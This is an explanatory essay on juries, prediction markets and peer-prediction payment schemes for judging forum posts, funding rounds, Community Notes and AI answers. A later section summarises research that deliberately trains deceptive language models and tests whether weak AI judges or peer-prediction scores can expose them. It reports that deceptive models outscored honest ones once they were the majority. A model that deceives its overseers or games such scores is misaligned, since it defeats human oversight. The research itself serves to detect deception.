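Traders could also bet on how a jury should be chosen, sized and informed. Hanson's *Meta Jury Markets* uses "jury" for any procedure that picks one ruling from a fixed list, including a single judge, a panel of volunteers or another market. People would pay a fee to enter a plan in a tournament. One plan might use seven trained volunteers with ten minutes a post, and another might use three experts with half an hour. Traders would forecast how well each plan would perform, and the organiser would run the winning plan and reward whoever proposed it.

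If the true answer eventually becomes known, traders can forecast how well calibrated a jury will be. A jury is well calibrated if, for example, things it calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Among well-calibrated juries, the most confident is also the most accurate. But nobody will ever discover whether an angry review was truly harassment. For such cases, Hanson suggests forecasting consistency instead, measured by how close a jury's rulings come to those of similar juries. The organiser would run the top two plans and compare their rulings.

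Choosing juries for their consistency can favour the less accurate ones. In the earlier example with sarcastic posts, two separate juries of eleven would agree on 87% of posts, and two juries of three on 74%. A tournament based on agreement would choose the juries of eleven, although they are right 57% of the time and the juries of three 61%. The larger juries agree more because they misread sarcasm more consistently. Hanson limits the idea to juries that are informative enough, which rules out a panel that always finds no breach, but the juries in this example would probably meet that condition.

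The forum could guard against this by mixing in posts whose answers it has established with unusual care, perhaps by asking the people who wrote them what they meant and having specialists review the thread. Traders would then forecast how many of those posts each jury would get right. Fifty posts would be enough to identify a jury that misreads most sarcasm, as long as some of the posts are sarcastic.

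## What should be done when jurors disagree?

The forum can use posts with known answers to find a jury that misreads sarcasm, but most split verdicts have no known answer to compare them with. How the forum should respond to a split depends on its cause. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates careless errors from missing information, unclear instructions and personal values. Any of these four can divide a jury checking a chatbot's answers.

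Suppose a chatbot writes that adults can take up to 4 grams of paracetamol a day, and a hurried juror misreads this as 4 grams at a time and marks the answer as dangerous. Adding jurors will usually get a careless error like this outvoted, unless the wording leads many people to make the same mistake. Discussion also works, because another juror only has to point to the sentence to show what it says.

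Jurors may disagree because information is missing. For example, a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with "my blood pressure pills" and the chatbot says yes, but nobody names the pills. Jurors who imagine different drugs will reach different verdicts. Adding jurors only shows which guess is most common, and discussion helps only if someone can find out which drug it is. Otherwise the forum has to tell jurors what to assume, for instance that the answer is unsafe if it would be wrong for any common blood pressure drug.

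Jurors can also disagree because the question is ambiguous. For example, the forum might ask whether a chatbot's summary of a report is "accurate" when every sentence in it is true but it omits the report's main finding. Some jurors take "accurate" to mean free of false statements, while others think a summary must also leave the right impression. A bigger jury would only show how many people read the word each way. Discussion can reveal the ambiguity, but the forum then has to rewrite the question. The user's request can be ambiguous too. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces some disagreements over AI answers to requests with several valid readings, and others to tastes in length, format and technical detail.

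Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke about a religion and it writes one. Jurors may agree on what the joke says and what they are being asked to judge, yet weigh offence against free expression differently. Adding jurors will give a more precise measure of this split but won't remove it. Discussion may change a few minds, but there is no reason to expect it to produce a single answer.

A four-to-three vote doesn't show why the jurors disagreed. One way to find out is to show them some items twice, weeks apart. Jurors who contradict themselves were probably careless or guessing, while jurors who keep giving the same opposed answers are applying different standards. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found clearly different standards among experts rating chatbot answers about mental health. When scoring how well the answers kept appropriate boundaries, one expert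 gave 92% of them a 2, while another's scores ranged from 3 to 5.

### What 40% disagreement means

In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Niemerg suggests that the 40% disagreement over rankings in Deep Funding's trial came partly from different views of what Ethereum should value and partly from the difficulty of an unfamiliar task.

We can't tell from the 40% figure alone whether more jurors would have helped. Two jurors would disagree about 40% of the time if jurors split 72% to 28% on every pair of projects (2 × 0.72 × 0.28 ≈ 0.40). A jury of eleven would then pick the more popular project roughly 95% of the time. But two jurors would also disagree 40% of the time if jurors were unanimous on a fifth of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, and adding jurors wouldn't settle the evenly split pairs. The organisers could find out which case is closer to the truth by giving a few dozen pairs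 to ten jurors each.

### One answer of 999 to 1

Deep Funding also has to combine its jurors' conflicting ratios. Suppose four jurors say that project A is worth 2, 3, 4 and 999 times as much as project B. The ordinary average is 252, almost entirely because of the fourth juror. Least squares, which minimises the contest's log-ratio penalty, gives 12.4, or 2.9 without the fourth juror.

Huber loss, an alternative that Deep Funding also uses, squares small errors but penalises large ones only in proportion to their size. For an error *u* and a threshold *δ*, the penalty is:

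- *u*²/2 if *u* is between −*δ* and *δ*
- *δ*(|*u*| − *δ*/2) otherwise

With *δ* set at 1, the best ratio for the four answers is 4.0. The answer of 999 still pulls the result upwards, but no more than an answer of 20 would. If A and B shared $10,000, A would get $9,260 under least squares, $8,010 under Huber loss and $7,430 without the fourth juror.

Least squares works best if jurors' errors follow a bell curve, so that even an extreme answer carries information. Huber loss allows for a few answers that are wrong for other reasons, such as a typing mistake or a misunderstood scale. But the fourth juror might be the only one who knows that B no longer works, and Huber loss would then discount the best-informed answer.

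Huber loss can treat a minority's values as errors. Suppose six jurors say A is worth four times as much as B, and four say B is worth four times as much as A. Least squares gives a ratio of 1.3 in A's favour, while Huber loss gives 2.1. The Huber result is closer to the majority's view because the method limits the influence of the four dissenters, even though none of them made a mistake.

The real answer of 999 to 1 was probably not the only reason Solidity got a quarter of the money. The trial had about 28 comparisons per project, so changing one answer from 5 to 999 under least squares would raise the logarithm of a project's weight by roughly (ln 999 − ln 5)/28, or 0.19. That would take Solidity from about 22% of the money to 25%. The new round has about four comparisons per project, so the same change would multiply a project's weight by nearly four.

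Huber loss doesn't guarantee sensible results either. According to Gasquez, the pilot used it and still gave 30% to the repository of Ethereum's improvement proposals, a share that jurors found unreasonable. He also says that the formula greatly affects both grants and traders' profits, and that nobody has settled who should choose it. Yeung and colleagues used Huber loss for the market and least squares for the contest, so the same verdicts could produce two different "correct" answers. The organisers should at least commit to a formula before anyone bets, and publish what the grants would have been under the other one.

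### What a price of 60 cents means

If the contract on the angry review trades at 60 cents, traders may think there is a 60% chance that every juror will find a breach. They might think this if the verdict depends on a fact that will come out later, such as whether a quotation is genuine. Or they may be nearly certain that 60% of the people in the jury pool see a breach and 40% don't. The wording of the contract determines how well people can tell these two cases apart from the price.

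| What the contract pays, with a jury of seven | 60% chance that all seven find a breach, 40% chance that none do | 60% of a large jury pool sees a breach |
|---|---|---|
| $1 if a majority finds a breach | 60 cents | 71 cents |
| The share of jurors who find a breach | 60 cents | 60 cents |
| $1 if one randomly chosen juror finds a breach | 60 cents | 60 cents |
| $1 if two randomly chosen jurors disagree | 0 cents | 48 cents |

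A majority contract can trade at a high price even when one side has only a modest lead. With 101 jurors, it would trade at about 98 cents in the divided case, and anyone who took that as a measure of agreement would be badly misled. The forum could add a small market on whether two jurors will disagree, or ask traders to predict both the majority verdict and the share of votes.

The contract's wording can also change what the forum does. Suppose there is a 20% chance that everyone in the pool will see a breach and an 80% chance that only 40% will. A contract that pays out according to the share of jurors who see a breach would trade at 52 cents, so a forum that hides every post priced above 50 cents would hide this one. A contract on the majority of seven jurors would trade at 43 cents, and the post would stay up. The forum should use the majority contract if it wants to imitate its jury,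 and the share contract if it wants strong agreement to count for more than a narrow majority.

If one random juror settled each contract, the forum's 3,500 weekly votes could check 3,500 posts instead of 500, and the price would still estimate the share of the pool that sees a breach. But traders' payouts would be more erratic, and no other jurors could outvote a careless one. The forum would probably want to keep full juries for posts whose authors appeal.

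Deep Funding's market works like the share contract because its tokens pay out in proportion to the weight that jurors give each project. A price of 3.1% is therefore an expected weight, and it doesn't show whether jurors agree. Yeung and colleagues hope that the price can be more accurate than the verdicts. They treat a juror's estimate as the project's true value plus bias and noise, and argue that traders who can't predict the bias will trade towards the true value. Keeping jurors' names secret would help by hiding their individual leanings, but traders may still know that the whole pool leans towards, say, developer tools. If jurors disagree because they have different values, there may be no true value for the price to approach.

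### A committee that decides which verdicts count

In the $350,000 round, traders must also predict which verdicts the committee of three will accept. Judging verdicts by their written reasons is a reasonable way to catch careless errors, because a juror who has confused two projects will often reveal it in the explanation. But it works poorly when jurors disagree over values, since the committee may find a juror's reasons strong when it already shares that juror's values.

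The committee can reverse a result by rejecting only a few verdicts. Suppose ten jurors compare two projects and six prefer A. If the committee accepts all four verdicts for B but only three of the six for A, B wins by four to three. The operators plan to track the share of verdicts the committee accepts, but that share would be 70% here, which might look high enough that nobody would notice the reversal.

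According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, two of the committee's three members come from the Dev Tools Guild, an association whose projects were in the trial and carried over to this round, and the third operates the round. Any two members can add another. The members may well be honest, but a project that loses money because they rejected a verdict will have reason to doubt the result, and traders who know them will have an advantage.

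*Weight Allocation Mechanism Evals* recommends simple rules for whoever judges a funding mechanism, because fewer adjustable settings leave less room for hidden privilege. The committee could list in advance its grounds for rejecting a verdict, such as a missing reason or a mistaken project, and keep every other verdict. It could also publish the weights with and without the rejected verdicts. If the resulting grants are nearly the same, the committee has little power in practice. If they differ a lot, a separate group should review the rejections before the market pays out.

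### Does averaging hide minorities?

Combining verdicts can erase dissenting views. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* argues that when experts differ as consistently as its raters did, their average reflects no expert's judgement. A majority vote can be even worse, because a group with 30% of the seats may lose on every post that matters to it. Combining ratings also makes it harder to see how weak a standard they provide. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that when human raters disagree, comparing AI judges with their pooled ratings often makes the AI judges appear to match or surpass people.

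As defenders of averaging usually point out, the forum must either hide the angry review or leave it up, so some jurors will be disappointed either way. If it stops averaging their votes, whoever sets the default makes the decision. The forum therefore needs a rule, but the rule doesn't have to be a simple majority of whoever turns up, and the forum can publish the votes alongside the decision.

Publishing a vote of four to three takes almost no effort and shows the poster that the case was close. But Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Jury Learning* that the size of a split is rarely enough for someone making a decision, who also needs to know who disagrees and why. They describe a classifier for toxic comments whose accuracy score was 0.95 against the majority's labels but 0.73 once researchers properly counted everyone else's (on this measure, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

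"Jury Learning" describes a system in which the person running a classifier explicitly chooses the make-up of the jury, for example six women and six men. The system learns from past ratings how each annotator would judge a new comment. It repeatedly draws annotators who fit the chosen make-up and predicts their votes. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse a decision.

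Eighteen moderators of online communities tried the system. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset's implicit jury, and these changes altered 14% of the classifications. The choice of jury therefore matters, but there was no neutral standard for checking whether the altered classifications were better. The system's average error in predicting an individual's rating was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives everyone the same answer. Because the jurors' votes are predictions, a forum would still need real members of each group to spot-check them.

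A forum could use the same idea in a market by opening a separate contract on each community's jury. Gasquez suggests something similar for Deep Funding, with developers, funders and users each keeping their own set of weights and the funding organisation choosing among them. This would at least make the choice visible, though the organisation would still be the one making it. Separate juries also leave fewer verdicts for each community. If the forum divides its 500 weekly verdicts among five communities, each gets only 100.

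### Requiring agreement across groups

The forum could require groups that usually disagree to reach the same verdict before it acts, instead of choosing one group's jury. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) scores a statement by the lower of two groups' approval rates, and notes that the discussion platform Pol.is multiplies the rates instead. Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. One AI-written note gets approval from 90% of A and 20% of B, and another gets approval from 60% of A and 55% of B. The first has higher overall approval (67% to 58%), but the second scores higher on both the lower rate (0.55 to 0.20) and the product (0.33 to 0.18).

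Community Notes on X has to discover the groups from the ratings themselves. Its core model predicts a rating as follows:

rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is a general average, *i*ᵤ is the rater's generosity and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness. The numbers *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a line that mostly separates left from right. If only one side likes a note, the last term mostly accounts for this, and *i*ₙ stays low. X publishes a note if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40, *f*ₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further tests.

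X replaced a simple majority rule with this model in February 2022. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared about seven months on either side of the change. Contributors became less divided into two camps, including those who were active in both periods. They also became more negative, with hostile ratings rising from 32% to 39% of interactions. Ten independent evaluators gave the later notes a higher average score, 28.8 against 15.5, but with 80 notes from each period the difference wasn't statistically significant. Other things on the platform also changed over those months, so the new rule may not explain all of these differences.

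The rule's drawback is that few notes are published, and those appear late. X publishes only 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026). One reason is that the model in effect gives every note about nine imaginary ratings of zero. A note with nine real ratings therefore needs them to average 0.80, after allowing for raters' viewpoints and generosity, to reach the 0.40 threshold. Laprevotte found that a third of 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed the other main tests had good enough ratings but too few of them. Waiting often doesn't help, because 44% of the older notes in that third received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

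Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong, and its opposition at least as weak, as that of several notes X has already published. Applied to 857,256 past notes, this rule published 75% of the notes X had published, plus 35,945 that X had not. A sample of the public rated these additional notes about as highly as the notes that only X's rule had published. Because the test used past ratings, it can't show how raters would behave if they knew the new rule.

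Cross-group agreement also works badly on the subjects that divide people most. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that the watchdog NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the false posts it identified about the US midterm elections. Divided raters may be only part of the explanation, since a post also goes without a note if nobody writes one or rates it in time.

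A single line from left to right may miss some important divisions. *Two Fault Lines* refitted the model with a second line, which appears to measure trust in institutions such as health agencies. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that were neutral on the second line and 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. Some of the unpublished notes may simply have been less helpful. But if two people share politics and differ sharply over whether to trust official statistics, the current model doesn't count their agreement on a note as unusual.

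X has let AI systems write Community Notes since July 2025, and people still rate the notes, so Community Notes now also checks AI outputs. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that most published AI notes appear on posts where no human had proposed a note. Human writers are still needed, since 41% of posts with a published note have none written by an AI.

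The forum's main difficulty is deciding what to do when groups disagree. X leaves the post alone. If the forum did the same with harassment, it would leave up abuse that its targets recognise but other users don't, so a rule meant to protect minorities from a majority would fail them. Removing posts whenever groups disagree would let any group silence another. Requiring cross-group agreement therefore suits decisions where doing nothing does little harm, such as whether to add a note, better than decisions about removing a post.

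If the forum were choosing ten AI-written answers to display instead of ruling on one post, it could also use proportional representation. A fifth of the users could then secure about two of the ten places, even for answers everyone else dislikes. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares proportional representation with cross-group selection.

### Discussion and appeals

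Discussion takes time, so the forum should reserve it for disagreements that it can resolve or learn from. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a process that selects cases where disagreement, rather than ambiguity, is the main source of uncertainty. Group members see one another's judgements and explain the criteria they used. They then write a guideline for similar cases, not just a verdict on the current one. On the forum, an hour spent deciding when an angry review becomes harassment could settle hundreds of later posts. Since a new guideline changes what traders are trying to predict, the forum should apply it only to markets that open afterwards.

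Appeals need some limit, because a second jury's verdict depends partly on who happens to be drawn. If 60% of the jury pool sees a breach, a poster who loses before one jury of seven has a 29% chance of winning before the next, even with no new evidence. A larger appeal jury would reduce this chance, but it would also make the majority's values more certain to prevail. The forum could instead require the poster to identify evidence that the first jury lacked, such as the film that a quoted insult came from, or a rule that it misread.

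## Can evaluators be paid when no human verdict is available?

A jury that rules on only one post in twenty still gives the forum verdicts to score forecasts against. If the forum can't find jurors, or wants ratings of AI answers that no volunteer is qualified to judge, it can only compare evaluators' reports with one another.

The simplest scheme pays two evaluators whenever they give the same answer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) traces it to a 2004 computer game in which two strangers labelled the same image and scored if their labels matched. The game labelled images cheaply, but it gave players a reason to hide what they knew. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better by typing "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

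Evaluators paid for agreeing with each other can also skip the work. Say two evaluators rate a chatbot's answers as accurate or inaccurate and earn $1 for each match. Half the answers are accurate, and each evaluator, reading carefully, is independently right 80% of the time. Two careful evaluators agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of answers. If both instead rate the longer half of the answers accurate and the rest inaccurate, they agree on all of them without reading any. They don't need to agree on this beforehand, as long as each expects the other to go by length.

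A common fix is to subtract the rate at which the two evaluators' verdicts match when each judges a different answer, because that rate shows how much they would agree regardless of the answer.

| What both evaluators do | Agreement on the same answer | Agreement on different answers | Pay per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | 68% | 50% | 18 cents |
| Call every answer accurate | 100% | 100% | 0 |
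| Call the longer half accurate | 100% | 50% | 50 cents |

The fix removes the reward for giving the same answer every time, but evaluators still earn nearly three times as much for measuring length as for reading.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that a payment rule cannot always make careful evaluation the better choice for evaluators if it uses only their reports and doesn't require the operator to know in advance how opinions are distributed. If a signal takes no effort to observe and matches across evaluators exactly as often as their careful verdicts do, the reports follow the same pattern whichever one they use. The pay is then the same, so all the evaluators are better off reporting the signal.

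### Peer prediction

Peer prediction pays evaluators for how well their reports predict other evaluators' reports, which is not always the same as matching them. In the original 2005 version, the operator turns each report into a forecast of another evaluator's report and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule.

This helps most with rare findings. If 5% of the forum's posts are breaches and each evaluator's reading is right 80% of the time, most posts that look like breaches are not. When Ana sees a breach in a post, she has only a 17% chance of being right, and Ben has a 30% chance of also reporting a breach. Under agreement pay, she should report "no breach", which has a 70% chance of matching Ben's report.

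Under peer prediction, if Ana reports a breach, the operator forecasts a 30% chance that Ben will too. If she reports no breach, the forecast is 21%. The true chance is 30%, so an honest report gets the better score on average. With the squared penalty, though, her average penalty is only slightly lower if she is honest (0.212) than if she lies (0.221), so the forum would have to attach a large sum of money to each point for Ana to notice the difference.

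The operator also has to know the 5% and the 80%, and the evaluators have to believe the same figures, an assumption called a common prior. Some later schemes ask evaluators to predict each other's answers, so the operator doesn't need to know the figures. Others estimate the figures from reports on many items, as the repair in the table does.

The usual proof shows that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that if everyone else is honest, nobody gains by being dishonest. The proof doesn't rule out other equilibria. If Ben judges by length, Ana may do best by judging by length too. Honest reports can also be wrong, and two evaluators who sincerely misread the same sarcastic post can both earn good pay.

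Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for paying people without ground truth and found only limited and generally weak evidence that they make people more truthful. One reason is that most are very hard to explain, and people can't respond to an incentive they don't understand. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which participants reported honestly, and one in which they settled on uninformative reports.

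### Do spot checks work better?

If trusted evaluators can check some of the reports, the operator can pay for the unchecked ones either by peer prediction or at a flat rate. Gao and colleagues found that peer prediction requires more checks than flat pay, even though it uses information that flat pay ignores.

To see why, suppose that carefully reading one of the chatbot's answers takes 10 cents' worth of time. The forum pays $1 whenever an evaluator matches a trusted verdict. A careful reader matches 80% of the time, and someone who judges by length matches 50%. If the forum pays a flat amount for unchecked answers, careful reading raises an evaluator's expected pay by 30 cents times the chance of a check. Reading is worthwhile if that gain is at least 10 cents, so the forum has to check at least a third of the answers, regardless of what other evaluators do.

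Now the forum replaces the flat pay with $1 for agreeing with another evaluator. If everyone else judges answers by length, someone who starts reading them gains 30 cents on average when there is a check but loses 50 cents when there isn't. Reading is worthwhile only if the forum checks at least 75% of answers. A weaker goal is to make honest reading pay better for the whole group than judging by length, but this still requires checking 68%. Subtracting chance agreement doesn't change either figure.

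Peer prediction rewards evaluators for doing what the group does. If the group is skimming, spot checks have to outweigh both that reward and the effort of evaluating carefully. With flat pay, they only have to outweigh the effort. Gao and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, every general-purpose peer-prediction scheme they knew of needs at least as many spot checks as flat pay to make honesty the equilibrium that everyone prefers. They had also used flat pay with spot checks for three years for peer grading in a large class, and reported that it worked well.

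A forum that checks only 5% of answers can compensate by paying more per match. At $6.67 per match, careful readers earn about 27 cents an answer on average and people who judge by length earn 17 cents, so the difference just covers the value of the time spent reading. Careful readers' total pay is more than twice the value of that time, because the forum also pays for lucky matches.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, argue that Gao and colleagues' comparison is unfair to peer prediction. The comparison keeps the reward for each check fixed, although an operator with few checks could raise it. It pays for each item separately, although ranking evaluators and giving prizes often motivates more effort for the same money. It also assumes that everyone who skims an item gets exactly the same signal, which by itself makes peer prediction useless.

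One proposed measure, spot check equivalence, is the share of items a spot-checking scheme would have to check to motivate evaluators as well as a given peer scheme does. A value of 0 means the peer scheme is no better than paying at random, and 1 means it is as good as checking every item. One way to calculate it is to measure how closely the peer scheme's scores track the true quality of evaluators' work, then find the checking rate at which spot-checking scores track quality equally well.

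In the main simulation, 50 evaluators each rated 50 of 500 items. When effort was 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, paying evaluators for simple agreement with each other worked better than checking 60% of the items, while several more elaborate schemes did slightly worse than checking 50%. The peer schemes did much worse at low effort because comparing one careless report with another gives little information.

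Simple agreement did so well partly because the simulation left out its main weakness. Evaluators who made no effort answered at random instead of using length or another shared shortcut, and everyone honestly reported what they saw. The value of peer prediction therefore depends on how much the evaluators' shortcuts overlap. Xu and colleagues accept that shared shortcuts are a serious problem in practice. For example, people labelling AI answers can judge whether an answer sounds authoritative much more easily than whether it is true.

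The forum could test for such shortcuts by including some short answers known to be right and some long ones known to be wrong. Another scheme that Xu and colleagues cite pays careful evaluators a second reward for predicting what skimmers will say. Careful readers can earn both rewards because they can also see how long an answer is.

### A market that settles itself

The self-resolving market of Srinivasan and colleagues uses peer prediction to pay traders and combines what they know into a single forecast:

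1. Traders arrive one at a time, see the earlier forecasts and replace the latest one with their own.
2. After each forecast, a random draw may close the market.
3. When the market closes, the last few traders get a flat fee.
4. The market scores everyone else by how much they improved on the previous forecast, with the final forecast standing in for a verdict.

If a trader moves the forecast from *q*₀ to *q* and the final forecast is *r*, the trader's pay is:

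*b* × [*r* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀))]

This is the logarithmic market scoring rule with a probability in place of a yes-or-no result. If *b* is $100, a trader who moves the forecast from 50% to 80% earns $33 if the final forecast is 90% and loses $22 if it is 50%. The market can also sell ordinary shares, where each yes share pays the final probability in dollars instead of $1 or nothing.

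The flat fee is needed because traders near the end could otherwise profit from misleading whoever comes last. Srinivasan and colleagues give the example of a trader whose evidence lowers her estimate from 50% to 49%, but who could equally have found evidence that raised it to 99%. The only trader after her knows almost nothing. If she falsely reports 99%, he believes her and ends the market at about 99%, close to her forecast. Her log score is then about −0.06, compared with −0.69 if she reports truthfully.

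If enough people with their own information trade after a trader who lies, they will correct the lie before the market closes. The proof gives a formula for how many are enough. If every trader reads a post correctly 80% of the time, 21 later traders will keep a lie from shifting the expected final forecast by more than one percentage point. At 60% accuracy, it takes 149. Honesty can become a trader's best strategy with fewer later traders. Six are enough at either level of accuracy when a trader's evidence can only point to "breach" or "no breach", but the number rises if traders can hold more finely graded opinions.

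The operator sets the chance that the market closes after each forecast. A chance of 1 in 26 would give 20 scored traders on average, followed by six with flat pay. An average of 26 people is a lot for one angry review, and the forum has to pay six of them whatever they forecast.

The proof assumes that traders are rational, share a common prior and receive conditionally independent signals. Condorcet's theorem needs the same kind of independence, and sarcasm violates it in both cases. If most traders misread a sarcastic post in the same way, the final forecast will be confident and wrong, and the market will pay the traders who moved the forecast toward the wrong answer.

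The traders in this model also get their information without effort. If reading a post takes time, they may prefer to leave the forecast unchanged. When everyone expects everyone else to repeat the current forecast, nobody gains by changing it. Traders in this equilibrium earn only the flat fees. Honest trading pays more, but it is worthwhile only if the extra pay makes up for the time spent reading.

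One variant pays people sooner by comparing each forecast with one a fixed number of steps later, but it has a worse flaw. If that number is even, traders can each earn unlimited pay by alternating between 0% and 100%. This is one reason Srinivasan and colleagues prefer to score everyone against a single final forecast. They also suggest that an operator with enough trusted people could let them trade last. On the forum, this would bring back a small jury whose members give probabilities after seeing everyone else's.

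Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments but report none. The closest evidence in Lehmann's review is a trial with 1,284 online participants and ten forecasting tasks. One group learned that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of separately recruited "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasting. This group was significantly more accurate than participants who received no reward for accuracy. But its members had good reason to expect superforecasters to be close to the truth, while a trader on the forum may have no reason to expect that of whoever trades last.

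### Scoring AI models against one another

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to score language models. Several models answer the same question. Another model, called the expert although it may be far weaker, calculates the probability of one model's answer (the target) before and after it reads another's (the source). The source's score is:

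log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If reading the source's answer doubles the probability of the target's answer, the source gets ln 2, or 0.69. If it halves the probability, the source loses the same amount. Each model takes turns as source and target, and its overall score is its average as a source. Nobody needs to know the right answer, and the expert needn't be able to work it out.

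The experiments used models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters and about 37,000 questions from 85 subject areas. When the expert was a 7-billion-parameter model, larger versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 tended to score higher, as they should if the score measures quality.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether training on the score could make a model more truthful. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Then they retrained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters. Retraining on an AI judge's ratings worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

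The AI judges' main weakness was rating much larger models. When deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, its ratings were worse than random guessing at separating honest answers from deceptive ones. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew, including at gaps of more than 100 times. According to Qiu and colleagues, a strong expert learns little from the source because it can largely work out the answer itself, while a weak expert depends on the source, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and gets a lower score.

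Other results in the same paper are less encouraging. When the researchers compared scores with the correctness of individual answers, the correlation was 0.19 for an expert with 500 million parameters but −0.16 for one with 7 billion. A 7-billion-parameter AI judge reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best one, so the method still needs some ground truth for setup, though it runs without it afterwards.

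How well the scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical topics and 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so models tended to score higher on the topics where they were less accurate.

Even when the method works, it is unreliable on a single question. In tests of an honest and a deceptive version of the same model, the honest version scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on which models the researchers paired. Over hundreds of questions, even a 60% rate would usually expose the deceptive version, but the forum couldn't use the method to decide whether to trust one answer.

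The proof covers a single model that lies while the others are honest. With four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the liars outscored the honest models once half the group lied. A much smaller expert did better, though its results were mixed when three of the four models lied. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the experiments don't show how today's much stronger models would behave if they learned to optimise the score.

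### Do the assumptions hold when models share training data?

The simplest version of Qiu and colleagues' proof assumes that the models and the experts share a common prior. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may come closer to sharing a prior than people do. A second version allows different priors if there are many models and experts, all drawn independently from the same population. A forum that buys its models from three companies is far from meeting those conditions.

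Shared text also leads to shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often choose the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. In one benchmark, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated link. Choosing models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independence.

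*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports something similar for 46 hard science questions. All four models compared, including GPT-4.1 and versions of Claude, got six of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it. The sample was too small to rule out coincidence.

Peer prediction can reward shared mistakes. If three models repeat the same medical myth, one answer makes the other two easier to predict, so all three score well. A fourth model that gives the correct answer may score badly. Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed answer can also help an expert model predict where others will go wrong. But a correct answer about a drug doesn't necessarily help a small expert model predict which myth the other models will repeat.

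The proof for peer prediction is about honesty, so it doesn't rule out errors that most of the models share. A model that repeats a myth it has learned is reporting honestly. Peer prediction might therefore catch a model that gives answers it has reason to think are false, but it can't be relied on to catch a shared error. Someone still has to check a few answers against a source other than the models.

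### Letting test questions decide

In Hossain and colleagues' evidence markets, traders submit test questions, which replace the missing verdict on which AI model is best. Once the market has collected a set number of questions, *K*, it calculates each model's support, the share of those questions that the model answers correctly.

The market then draws the winner at random, giving better odds to models with more support. If models A and B have support *θ*ᴬ and *θ*ᴮ, A's chance of winning is:

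exp(*θ*ᴬ/*τ*) / (exp(*θ*ᴬ/*τ*) + exp(*θ*ᴮ/*τ*))

The number *τ*, called the temperature, controls how random the draw is. Suppose A answers 70% of the questions correctly, B answers 50%, and *τ* is 0.1. A's chance is *e*⁷/(*e*⁷ + *e*⁵), or 88%. At a temperature of 1, it would be 55%, and at 0.02 it would be almost 100%.

The worse model wins the draw 12% of the time, but the draw decides only which bets pay. The operator can still look at the support figures and choose A. The randomness limits what traders can gain by hiding evidence. Suppose *K* is 100 and a trader who has bet on A holds ten questions that only B can answer. If she withholds them and ten questions like the other 90 take their place, A's support rises to about 78% and B's falls to 44%. A's chance of winning then rises from 88% to 97%. At a temperature of 1, it would rise only from 55% to 58%.

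Hossain and colleagues proved that, with two models, a trader who hides evidence can change either model's chance of winning by at most *m*/(2*Kτ*), where *m* is the number of questions the trader holds, *K* is the total number of questions, and *τ* is the temperature. If the trader holds ten of 1,000 questions and the temperature is 0.1, the limit is five percentage points. The operator can lower the limit by raising the temperature, but then the bets depend more on luck.

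The market also pays people for submitting evidence. It uses a logarithmic market maker whose *b* falls as good questions come in, and whoever submits a question receives part of the difference. If a question lowers *b* from $100 to $95 while both models are priced at 50 cents, the submitter earns 5 ln 2, or $3.47. If one model is already at 95 cents, the expected reward is about $1. The reward is therefore largest when traders are most uncertain, and people can earn money by writing good questions without betting on either model. The operator's largest possible loss is the same as if *b* had stayed at $100.

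The proofs assume traders already have questions, but in practice people have to write them. Someone who has bet on A will look for questions that A can answer and B can't. Suppose the models are equally good, each getting 60% of ordinary questions right. If A's backer fills 40 of the 100 places with questions that only A can answer, A's support is 76% and B's is 36%. At a temperature of 0.1, A then has a 98% chance of winning, although every question is genuine and has a correct answer. B's backers can add questions that only B can answer, but the result may then depend on who writes questions fastest.

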